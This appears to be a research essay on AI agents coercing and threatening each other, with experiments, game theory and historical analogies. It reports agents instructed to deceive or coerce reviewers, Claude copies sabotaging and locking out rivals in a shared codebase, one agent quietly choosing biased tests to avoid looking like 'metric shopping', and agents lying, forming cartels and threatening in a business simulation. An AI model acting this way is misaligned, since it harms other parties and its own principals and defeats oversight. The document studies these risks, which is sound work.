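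The review tool is badly suited to compellence because the coercer cannot withdraw a review after filing it. A target that has already received a bad review gains nothing by conceding unless it expects another.

### What the coercer gained

The coercer scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another slot that suits its team lead, and 0 for a clash or no meeting. In the baseline runs, both assistants had the same instructions to propose the preferred slot and describe their team lead's preferences accurately. They nearly always settled on the slot that was free for both.

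| Instruction to one assistant | Preferred slot | Another suitable slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate normally (baseline) | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Coercers got their preferred slot about 20 times as often as in the baseline, but their average score hardly rose. An assistant that can get 0.5 by compromising gains from holding out only if it wins more than half the time, and these coercers won just over half. If we score the target's team lead on the same scale, the average falls from about 0.5 to almost 0, because a clash and a missing meeting are both worth 0.

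By mistake, the coercion runs stopped after 8 messages instead of 12. Every coercion run without a meeting had reached that limit, and with four more messages, some might have ended in agreement. The 44.7% is therefore an upper bound, and the coercers' average score is a lower bound. More messages would probably not have ended all the deadlocks. The persuasion runs had the full 12, and more than a third still produced no meeting because the persuader insisted on its preferred slot to the end.

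### Which targets held out

Most of the deadlocks involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It accepted the coercer's slot in 13% of runs, and 83% of its runs ended without a meeting. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, accepted the coercer's slot in 79% of runs, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 73%. The table shows how much the coercer's average score changed from the baseline in each of the 18 pairs.

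| Coercer | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.13 (not significant) | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

Coercion clearly helped in nine pairs and clearly hurt in seven. Gemini and Grok got nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.6, although they could have had 0.5 by accepting a compromise.

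In every baseline run and 94% of persuasion runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compromised by placing a hold on the slot free for both, but it did so in only 27% of coercion runs. The shorter limit may explain part of this drop, and pressure may also have made the model less willing to compromise with the coercer. Giving in would not have helped its team lead's calendar, because a clash scores no better than a missing meeting, so only the review or the misconduct report could give it a reason to yield.

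The 53.5% figure depends on the mix of targets, which the researchers chose, so it is not comparable with the 41% success rate for threats between states or the 27% de-escalation rate in Payne's wargames. A coercer that could recognise the model it faced might pressure only Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini and compromise with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate would then be about 76%, even though no target had become easier to coerce.

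### Whether the threats did the work

About 43% of the coercion runs contained a stated threat. In the rest, the coercer mostly refused to change its position. The two Claude models almost never made threats (Opus 4.6 in 17 of about 420 scheduling runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of about 440), yet both gained a great deal against Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini and Grok made threats much more often and did worse.

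Holding firm therefore seems to have won most of these negotiations. Like Schelling's burned bridge, the order never to concede ruled out retreat, but nobody told the target about the order. The target could only see that the other assistant's hold stayed in place.

The threats may even have lowered scores. After adjusting for differences between pairs of models, runs with a stated threat and no false claims scored about 0.12 below the baseline, while coercion runs as a whole scored about 0.04 above it. But a coercer has little reason to threaten a target that agrees at once, so threats will be most common in the hardest negotiations. Grok also gained almost nothing from these two targets when it was told to persuade them, so it may be a poor negotiator in general.

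The effect of threats is even harder to isolate in the study's three oversight settings, where a reviewer agent had to approve or reject flawed work. In these settings, coercion had the smallest pooled effect of the three kinds of influence, and reviewers that rejected the work after a threat usually named the coercion and said it was irrelevant to their assessment.

Reviewers approved the work after a threat in 943 runs. In 99.7% of these runs, they approved either in their first reply or after the coercer had also argued its case. Their approval messages contained 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or the threatened harm, and none gave the threats as a reason to approve. If coercion means complying to avoid a threatened harm, these approvals may not be examples of it.

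Smith and colleagues offer two explanations. The arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers, or the reviewers may have yielded to the threats and used the arguments to save face, as a government under pressure may say it has reconsidered the merits of a demand.

We can infer little from the reviewers' silence about the threats. In the code review setting, organisational consequences were irrelevant to a flaw's severity under the reviewers' written policy, so a reviewer that cited a threat would have been admitting to a breach. The researchers also switched off the reviewers' step-by-step reasoning, so there was no private reasoning to compare with the public explanation.

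Approval rates are more informative, and they favour arguments over threats. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened and won approval in 18% of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its runs and also won approval in 18%. Gemini and Grok threatened in every run and won approval in 13% and 12%, respectively. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The face-saving explanation also implies that threats work best where reviewers can most easily find an excuse. The reviewers who checked compliance with privacy law had the most permissive instructions, but coercion had no detectable effect on them. Coercion raised approvals by 14 percentage points in code review, where the instructions were strictest. This counts against the face-saving explanation, although the settings differed in many other ways.

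The arguments explanation also has a difficulty, because instructions to persuade raised approvals in the privacy setting by 16 points, so arguments could sway those reviewers. Agents told to coerce may have argued less or argued badly, or their threats may have made reviewers distrust the arguments. Part of the measured effect also comes from the study's design, because coercion runs continued after a rejection, while baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated effect of a threat across the three settings fell to about 6 points.

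A fairly simple experiment could test whether the threat or the arguments led to the approval. Researchers could take a conversation that ended in approval, delete the threat, and have the same model write its reply again a hundred times. They could then restore the threat and delete the arguments. This kind of comparison is easy to run with AI agents, whereas historians cannot rerun the Suez crisis without the Soviet threat.

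### Telling a threat from an offer

A target also has to recognise a threat before it can decide how to respond. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, forthcoming work by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, addresses this problem. According to Smith and colleagues, it examines how language-model agents reason about threats and offers, but not how effectively they can use them.

The scheduling tools show why it can be difficult to distinguish threats from offers. An assistant that promises a glowing review in return for the 11:00 slot is making an offer, since a refusal leaves the other team lead no worse off than before, but one that promises a damaging review unless it gets the slot is making a threat. If the assistant says it will write an honest review of how the negotiation went, whether that is a threat depends on what it would have written anyway, which the target cannot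 see.

An agent that mistakes offers for threats will turn down good deals, and one that makes the opposite mistake will reward extortion. Instructions about threats assume that the agent can tell the two apart and also estimate the harm. In one prompt, Oesterheld and colleagues, whose agents redirect threats, tell the agent always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly or underwhelming ones, such as a protester's vow to stop watering their own houseplants.

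### A conflict that began without threats

In the scheduling negotiation, the coercer needed the other assistant's agreement to get its slot. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could get their way without anyone's agreement. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer and access to a shared fourth one, which ran a Python program. Each agent had instructions to rewrite that program in another language, but the language was different for each agent. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

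The conflict began when the agents noticed that something kept undoing their work. They all quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though each was only following its own instructions. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. Agents locked each other out of the shared computer, shut down each other's programs and disguised their interference. The sabotage became more aggressive over time.

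Anthropic describes no case in which an agent stated a demand and a penalty before it acted. The agents used brute force, and a warning would only have given the other agents time to defend themselves. A count of threats like Sechser's would leave out these cases, however much damage the agents did, and so would any estimate of how often threateners follow through.

This difference between the two experiments suggests that whether a conflict includes a threat depends largely on the agent's access rights. If Bob's rival can only buy advertisements, its agent has to persuade or threaten Bob to get him to leave. But an agent that a marketplace allowed to remove listings could take Bob's shop offline without messaging him. Restricting access would prevent that, but agents would probably make threats instead in some conflicts.

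### How the conflict ended

The researchers sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was runs that never settled.

The results depended heavily on the model. Runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

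Truces usually came after an agent worked out that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Agents removed their own sabotage, left messages in the shared code that explained the problem and apologised, and asked for a human to decide. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not. This fits Fearon's account of private information. The agents did not know each other's instructions, and in this case they had little reason to misrepresent their own.

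Looking only at whether agents end in a truce can miss harm they did earlier. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not by itself make agents more cooperative, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

The program could have only one final language, but Mythos 5 sometimes found a way around this. The agents agreed to test which version performed best and let the winner keep the codebase. This resembles Clifton's suggestion that two parties could settle a dispute by simulating a war. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the losing agents honoured the result.

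Settling the conflict through a contest avoided further sabotage, but the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for without consulting them. Bob, for example, might object that his agent had risked his place in the market on a contest it devised with his rival. In the runs where agents stopped and asked a human, the people affected could make that choice themselves.

All three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made agreement easier because copies tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If one copy is inclined to offer a truce, the others are probably inclined to accept it. A run that mixed Mythos 5 with a model that keeps escalating could end very differently.

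### Models that refuse to threaten may still do harm

Claude Sonnet 4.6's behaviour in one of the two studies would not have predicted its behaviour in the other. In the oversight settings, it refused 95% of the time when instructed to coerce a reviewer. In the shared codebase, where nobody asked it to harm anyone, it was among the models that escalated most. An explicit order to threaten is easy to recognise as wrong, but an order to rewrite a program looks harmless, and the harm came from how the agents dealt with obstacles. Developers therefore need to test both whether their models refuse to make threats and how they behave when another agent blocks an ordinary task.

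Models can also make threats without being told to. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition described in Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8. It is unclear how much each contributed. But if the training to resist hostile agents did contribute, training Bob's agent to stand up to his rival could also make it more likely to threaten other shops.

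## What machine speed changes

Two software agents can exchange a threat, a refusal and a counter-threat before either principal has read the first message. This speed has three effects that are easy to confuse. A short deadline leaves an agent less time to decide how to respond. Fast agents can take part in far more disputes in a day. Their principals also have less chance to step in before an agent does harm.

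These effects can occur separately. An agent could threaten ten thousand shops and give each a week to reply, creating many disputes with plenty of time in each. A marketplace could let agents bargain in milliseconds but require a person to approve any hostile act. A short deadline may not rush an agent, because a language model can compare several replies in the time a person takes to open the message. The deadline is a problem only if the agent has to wait longer for something it needs, such as a decision from Bob or next week's sales figures.

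### Why speed might lead to more executed threats

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some threateners carry out their threats because one side misread the other's demands, resolve or restraint.
2. Correcting a misreading takes time.
3. Machines that act at once leave no time for it.
4. Threats between machines will therefore end in execution more often.

The defence researcher Burgess Laird makes a military version of this argument in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary published by RAND, an American research organisation. Laird describes four ways in which autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis between the United States and Russia, and two of them depend on speed. A state that fears losing a war fought at machine speed may strike first, and fighting may move too fast for leaders to exchange signals and find a way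 out.

Slowing the weapons down would not by itself correct the other two mistakes. If NATO drone swarms attacked Russian air defences in Kaliningrad, Moscow might think an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. And a weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity might respond to an opponent's restraint by attacking harder.

The fear of being struck first also depends on whether the first move can disable the other side. Bob could still respond if his rival advertised first. But the Claude agents that fought over a shared computer could lock each other out, so acting early could decide the outcome. Anthropic reports that some of them also wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs. A script like that doesn't read messages, so it keeps running after a truce is offered until the agent that wrote it stops it.

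### Deadlines between states

If haste causes wars, crises with an ultimatum should end in war more often than others. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) tested this on 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. An ultimatum here means a specific demand with a deadline, backed by an open or implied threat of force. War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and 49 of the 344 without one (14%).

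The difference remained statistically insignificant after controls for the issue at stake, the involvement of major powers, the balance of power and other factors. The estimated odds of war were about 46% lower with an ultimatum, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 78% lower to 30% higher. The data are therefore evidence against a large increase in risk, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

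This is weaker evidence about machines than it looks. Many of the crises without an ultimatum probably contained no coercive threat. Governments also choose when to set a deadline, and Sechser notes that they rarely set one because they want to keep their options open. Fey and Kenkel expected no difference because governments choose how to bargain, and they warn that a deadline imposed from outside could still change the risk. Machine speed is closer to an imposed deadline, because Bob's agent may face a fast opponent whether or not anyone decided that speed was useful. Even President Bush's 48-hour ultimatum in 2003 gave a government time to meet and think.

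*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis of research on ordinary negotiation, found that negotiators conceded more and reached agreement more often under high time pressure. The effect was weaker against an inflexible opponent with a tough strategy, which describes most threateners. *Time to agree* (Pinfari, 2010), a thesis on territorial peace talks, notes that mediators increasingly use deadlines to break deadlocks, but that researchers have rarely studied whether the resulting agreements last. A deadline might therefore make targets more likely to comply, but also more likely to go back on their concessions later.

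In the games Payne ran with language models, nuclear use was more common when there was a deadline, though the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI will make escalation somewhat more likely in proxy wars, partly by shortening the time for decisions, but notes that governments de-escalated under high pressure during the Cold War.

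### RAND's wargame with autonomous systems

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame designed to explore machine speed directly. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, explained the design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

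They had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Instead, the game escalated until people died, and Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. The report concludes that the machines' speed led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

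The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This is a route to conflict separate from speed, because a side may hand decisions to machines to convince its opponent that it can't easily hold back. Automated retaliation can then serve as a commitment device.

The wargame shows that people who plan for such conflicts can lose control of one in a plausible scenario. It can't show how often this would happen, and without a slower version of the game for comparison, it can't show how much of the escalation was due to speed. It also predates today's AI agents, which can read and reply to messages, unlike a weapon that follows a fixed rule.

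### The flash crash and trading halts

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a wider fear that AI could lead to "flash wars". The term recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when major American share indices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to Westlaw Journal (2020).

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the sequence of events from the official report. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., one large seller, high-frequency traders (who use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second) and others drove futures on the S&P 500 share index down about 3%. For 14 seconds after 2:45, the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. They traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

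The exchange's software then paused trading in these futures for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one recovery after one pause can't prove that the pause caused it. But the case suggests that a very short pause can be useful if software can act during it, though Bob would need much longer than five seconds.

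Regulators then introduced halts for individual shares. The original rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A newer system later replaced this rule. Moise and Flaherty examined the newer system for the American markets regulator in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017).

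The evidence is better for the older circuit breakers that halt the whole market. In March 2020 they stopped all American share trading four times, for 15 minutes each time. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts increased trading, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares. It concludes that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market. According to Investment Executive, a trade group for stock exchanges also found that selling pressure eased after the halts, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

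The flash crash is evidence that fast programs can amplify each other's actions until most of them are worse off. It is limited as evidence about coercion because nobody in it made a demand or a threat. A trading halt works because most traders prefer to deal at sensible prices once they have had time to assess the market. But a threatener that fully understands its target and still wants to punish a refusal will do so when the pause ends.

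### When faster bargaining helps

Delay is also wasteful in many bargaining models, because whatever the parties are dividing loses value with every round. But delay can reveal information. A seller who lowers a price over time learns which buyers want the goods most, because those buyers would rather pay more than wait. If faster exchange revealed the same information, the parties could settle with less loss.

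But shortening a costly delay also makes it a weaker signal. In the earlier sunk-cost example, spending 6 units was enough to convince Bob that his rival was serious. A stand-off that costs the rival 1 unit a day in lost business would also convince Bob after six days, but six refusals in a single second would show nothing, because the rival would lose almost no business in that time. Agents can cut the time that people spend drafting messages and waiting for officials, but they still have to bear the loss that makes a signal convincing.

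Fey and Kenkel show that in some disputes delay reveals nothing. In their model, the threatener knows what the target would gain from a settlement but not how well it would do in a fight. A target that is going to fight does better by fighting at once, because waiting reduces what the fight is worth. Once only targets that won't fight remain, nobody gains by postponing a deal. The bargaining therefore ends after the first offer, however long each round takes.

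Speed can still change the first offer. Suppose Bob and his rival take turns proposing how to divide a market worth 1, with the rival going first. If rounds are slow and the market loses half its value in each one, waiting hurts Bob so much that the rival can demand up to 0.67. If rounds are fast and the market loses only 1% in each, Bob can make a counteroffer at almost no loss, so the rival can demand only about 0.50. A rival that would have demanded 0.6 in slow rounds has to ask for less in fast ones, so fewer targets would rather fight than accept. However, a rival that expects 0.6 from fighting would bargain if rounds were slow but attack immediately if they were fast. Faster exchange is therefore safer when the threatener gains nothing by carrying out its threat.

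The model leaves out two situations in which haste is most dangerous. It excludes surprise attacks, where the result of a fight depends on who moves first, and it assumes that no new information arrives from outside. If Bob's sales figures will show next week that he can't survive the advertisements, a one-second deadline forces his agent to decide without those figures, however fast it can think.

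### What agents could use instead of delay

An agent that can't show resolve by holding out for days can still show it by giving up something else. It could make a payment it can't recover, stop taking other orders until the dispute ends, or spend computing power on a puzzle whose solution the other agent can check. But a puzzle that is expensive for a small shop to solve may cost a large company almost nothing.

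Military threats succeeded far more often when states also made a show of force, and agents would find it harder to find a substitute for such visible preparations. Mobilising troops takes time, and the target can see it happening and change its mind. An agent may need only a second to buy and publish an advertisement, so the target sees nothing between the threat and the harm. A threatener that wanted compliance could add a visible step by sending Bob a finished draft of the advertisement and a booking to publish it the following day.

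### How volume changes the harm

Sechser counts 210 recorded compellent threats by states between 1918 and 2001, or about 2.5 a year. By a loose upper estimate, states carried out 81 of them, or 39%. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents make 10,000 threats a day and carry out 0.1% of them, or 10 a day. The agents would carry out more than 81 threats within nine days, even though their execution rate would be almost 400 times lower.

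A count of executed threats doesn't measure how bad each one is, and a war is far worse than an advertising campaign. The calculation is useful for comparing agents with other agents. If agents make ten times as many threats, the execution rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of executed threats the same.

A low execution rate can also hide a lot of extortion. The table shows two invented days, using the payoffs from the illustrative threat game, in which a target loses 5 units by giving in and carrying out the threat destroys 12 units in total.

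| | Nearly every target gives in | Every target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Targets that comply | 9,980 | 0 |
| Threats executed after refusal | 10 | 10 |
| Units handed to threateners | 49,900 | 0 |
| Units destroyed | 120 | 120 |

The execution rate is 0.1% on both days. On one day, threateners rarely have to act because their targets believe them, and on the other, nearly all of them are bluffing. An operator that tracked only executed threats could not tell the two days apart.

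The number of threats agents will make is uncertain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that coercive conflict could take fewer resources, become more widespread and be harder to detect if AI systems improve more at cyberattacks than at defence. Anthropic thinks interactions between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make the agents' interactions go well.

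The average may also hide sudden bursts, because copies of the same model tend to make the same decision at the same time. In one Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. The experiment showed congestion, not coercion, but an average of 10 executed threats a day could similarly mean none for months and then thousands in an afternoon.

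### Pauses and human review for AI agents

Researchers have begun to adapt trading halts for AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers with several levels, from higher transaction fees or rate limits for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. A sudden rise in transactions between agents or a single group taking over an unusual share of resources could trigger one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, so that companies, regulators and other agents have time to respond.

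A rate limit would probably have helped with the flooded job queue. But a single threat can ruin Bob without any unusual traffic, so a circuit breaker triggered by volume would not stop it. A mandatory delay before any hostile act would address both cases, provided the marketplace could recognise such acts.

Stopping an agent after it has acted is often too late to prevent harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and notes that reversing completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Exchanges can at least cancel some obviously mistaken trades, whereas a marketplace that took down an advertisement about Bob could not make his customers forget it.

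When people step in also determines whether they can handle the volume. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each of 10,000 daily threats, the marketplace would need about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the 10 threats that agents were about to carry out would take 50 minutes. The smaller workload would also make careful review more likely. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's report on autonomous weapons, argues that short decision windows and excessive trust in machines turn human supervision into rubber-stamping.

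Bob can't create this delay alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when agents from several organisations share a system, no single organisation controls all of it. If Bob paused only his own agent, his rival's agent might treat the silence as a refusal and run the advertisements. A marketplace could instead hold every advertisement about a competitor for 24 hours and let the buyer cancel without charge. A cancellation fee would give the rival a reason to go ahead even after its agent realised that it had misread Bob.

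## What transparency and binding commitments change

A 24-hour pause lets agents correct a mistake only if they can learn something reliable about each other in that time. Governments mostly have to infer what their opponents can do and want. Software agents might one day show each other their records, instructions or even code, and make binding commitments that the other side can check. These abilities could prevent some conflicts, but they could also make threats more effective.

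### Three things an agent could reveal

| What the agent reveals | Example from Bob's dispute | Obstacle it could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How much advertising the rival can afford, and how long Bob could survive it | Disagreement about who would win |
| Intentions | How badly the rival wants the market, and what Bob would give up to avoid a fight | Disagreement about who would yield |
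| Decision procedure | The code that determines what the rival's agent does if Bob stays or leaves | Promises that the other side cannot trust |

A state can know an opponent's military strength without knowing its resolve, or the reverse. Fey and Ramsay (2011) give two historical examples in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

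The first two rows concern private information, and the third concerns the commitment problem Fearon described. The rival can change its intentions after revealing them, and even seeing its agent's code is reassuring only if nobody can change the code afterwards.

### When private information rules out a guaranteed peace

Fey and Ramsay asked whether any way of bargaining could guarantee peace between two states that each know something the other doesn't. In their model, the states dispute a prize worth 1, both would lose something by fighting, and either can reject a settlement and fight.

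Fey and Ramsay used the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure, however many offers, mediators or deadlines it has. Under this theorem, any result a procedure produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a simpler one, in which each side reports its private information and neither has a reason to lie. To show that no procedure always avoids war, it is therefore enough to show that none of these simpler ones does.

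If the states know each other's strength but not how much the other would lose by fighting, peace can be guaranteed. An arbitrator can offer each state a share equal to its chance of winning, and neither gains by refusing because both would lose something by fighting. But if peace is guaranteed, a state's expected share cannot depend on how little it would lose in a war, because every state would then claim to have little to lose. A state that would lose less can use that to get a larger share only by running some risk of war.

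Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. Peace can be guaranteed only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting reach a threshold. This threshold equals the sum of the two sides' best-case chances of winning, minus 1. A side's best-case chance is the one it would expect if it were as strong as it could be.

For example, suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Equal opponents each win half the time, and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects to win 65% of the time, so the threshold is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1, or 0.3. If each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, a strong side will not accept less than 0.55. A weak side can pretend to be strong, so it must get 0.55 as well. The two shares add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide.

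If the two sides could verify each other's strength, the problem would disappear, because a weak side could no longer pretend to be strong. A third party could also add the missing 0.1, and Fey and Ramsay suggest a powerful country or an international organisation might do this. But a marketplace that paid agents to settle would give them a reason to start disputes.

Bob's case is easier in one respect, because his rival wins nothing by running the advertisements and so both would always prefer to leave things as they are. The threshold matters more for agents that can take what they want, such as those with permission to remove a competitor's listing.

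### Showing strength without exposing a weakness

A strong state may refuse to prove its strength, even when doing so could prevent a war, because the proof would also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example. Country 2 could let inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more than that from attacking the other place, so it does not attack while it has to guess. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it demands more than Country 2 will accept, and they go to war.

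Bob could have the same problem. His accounts might prove that he can survive the advertising campaign, but they might also show which product keeps the shop in business, and the rival could then undercut him on it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses information only if the other side's device has committed to disclose its own and to follow an agreed plan. Bob's agent would open the accounts only to an agent whose code ruled out using them against him. If the other side submitted any other device, Bob's would reveal nothing and punish that side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure if its opponents tried to keep its payoff as low as possible, including all those that waste nothing. Fey and Ramsay's limit does not apply because neither side can lie about what it discloses or back out of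 the agreement.

States have tried simpler forms of inspection, such as the Treaty on Open Skies, which Clifton mentions. Its members agreed to let each other fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to observe military activity. An overflight can show where tanks are, but not what a government intends to do with them. Members could also leave, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia in 2021. It is hard to tell whether the flights prevented any conflict, because governments that accept inspection may already be less likely to fight. Clifton treats the lessons of such schemes as an open question.

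### Programs that read each other

Transparency about the decision procedure has no close equivalent between states. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. With Clifton's payoffs, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and lose 2. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, because the other player would still defect.

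The simplest program that solves the problem cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player loses only 1. A player who submits anything else faces defection and loses at least 2, so neither gains by switching. The players need no court, reputation or onlookers, even though they meet only once.

Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs can support any outcome, fair or unfair, that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against opponents trying to minimise its payoff.

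In the threat game with binding threats, one pair of programs can support the stable outcome in which no one makes threats, and another pair can support the one in which Bob always gives in.

Programs can even sustain harm that benefits neither side. Suppose the rival's program makes a threat half the time and Bob's refuses half of the threats, so the advertisements run in a quarter of encounters. Bob loses 3.75 on average and the rival gains 0.75. If Bob submitted a different program, the rival's would threaten him every time and he would lose at least 5. If the rival submitted a different program, Bob's would refuse every time and the rival would gain nothing. Neither side can gain by switching alone, although both could do better by changing their programs together.

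The simplest program is also fragile, because an extra space in one copy makes the two programs different and both players defect. Two shops that bought their agents from different companies would almost never have identical code. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program in 2019. It usually simulates the other program and responds to what that program would do, but it occasionally cooperates without checking, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends this approach to many more outcomes. It also proves that programs of this kind can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of random numbers.

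### Threats that the target can verify

If Bob can read the rival's code and see that it will certainly run the advertisements if he refuses its demand, he should give up anything worth less than 10 to avoid them. The rival could then raise its demand from 5 to nearly 10.

Bluffers would lose because Bob could see from their code that they would back down. Transparent code might therefore lead to fewer empty threats and less wasteful harm, but the remaining threateners might extract more from their targets.

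In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used three survey experiments in Britain to test whether people find automated threats more convincing. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

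| Sample | Effect of automation on the expected chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower |

In the first survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Respondents also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with automation, which may have frightened some of them into backing down. The second survey removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

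It is harder to explain why the members of Parliament were more willing to back down from the automated threat, since they thought it no more likely to end in nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members were less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine, or that they thought a retreat from it would be easier to justify to voters. If either explanation is right, automation can make a threat more effective without making it more credible.

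These results probably overstate how much a government would gain by announcing such a system, because the scenario leaves no doubt that the system exists. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was only partly automatic. If it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership, it passed the launch decision to an officer in a bunker. The experiments also provide no direct evidence of how an AI agent would respond to an automated threat.

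### Commitment races

Bob can also gain from binding himself. If his agent proves, before the rival has committed to anything, that it will never give in, the rival has no reason to make a threat. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and Clifton's agenda describes the resulting commitment race as a game of chicken. In that game, committing means binding oneself to carry out a threat unless the other side gives up the prize.

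| | B does not commit | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A does not commit | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A commits | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

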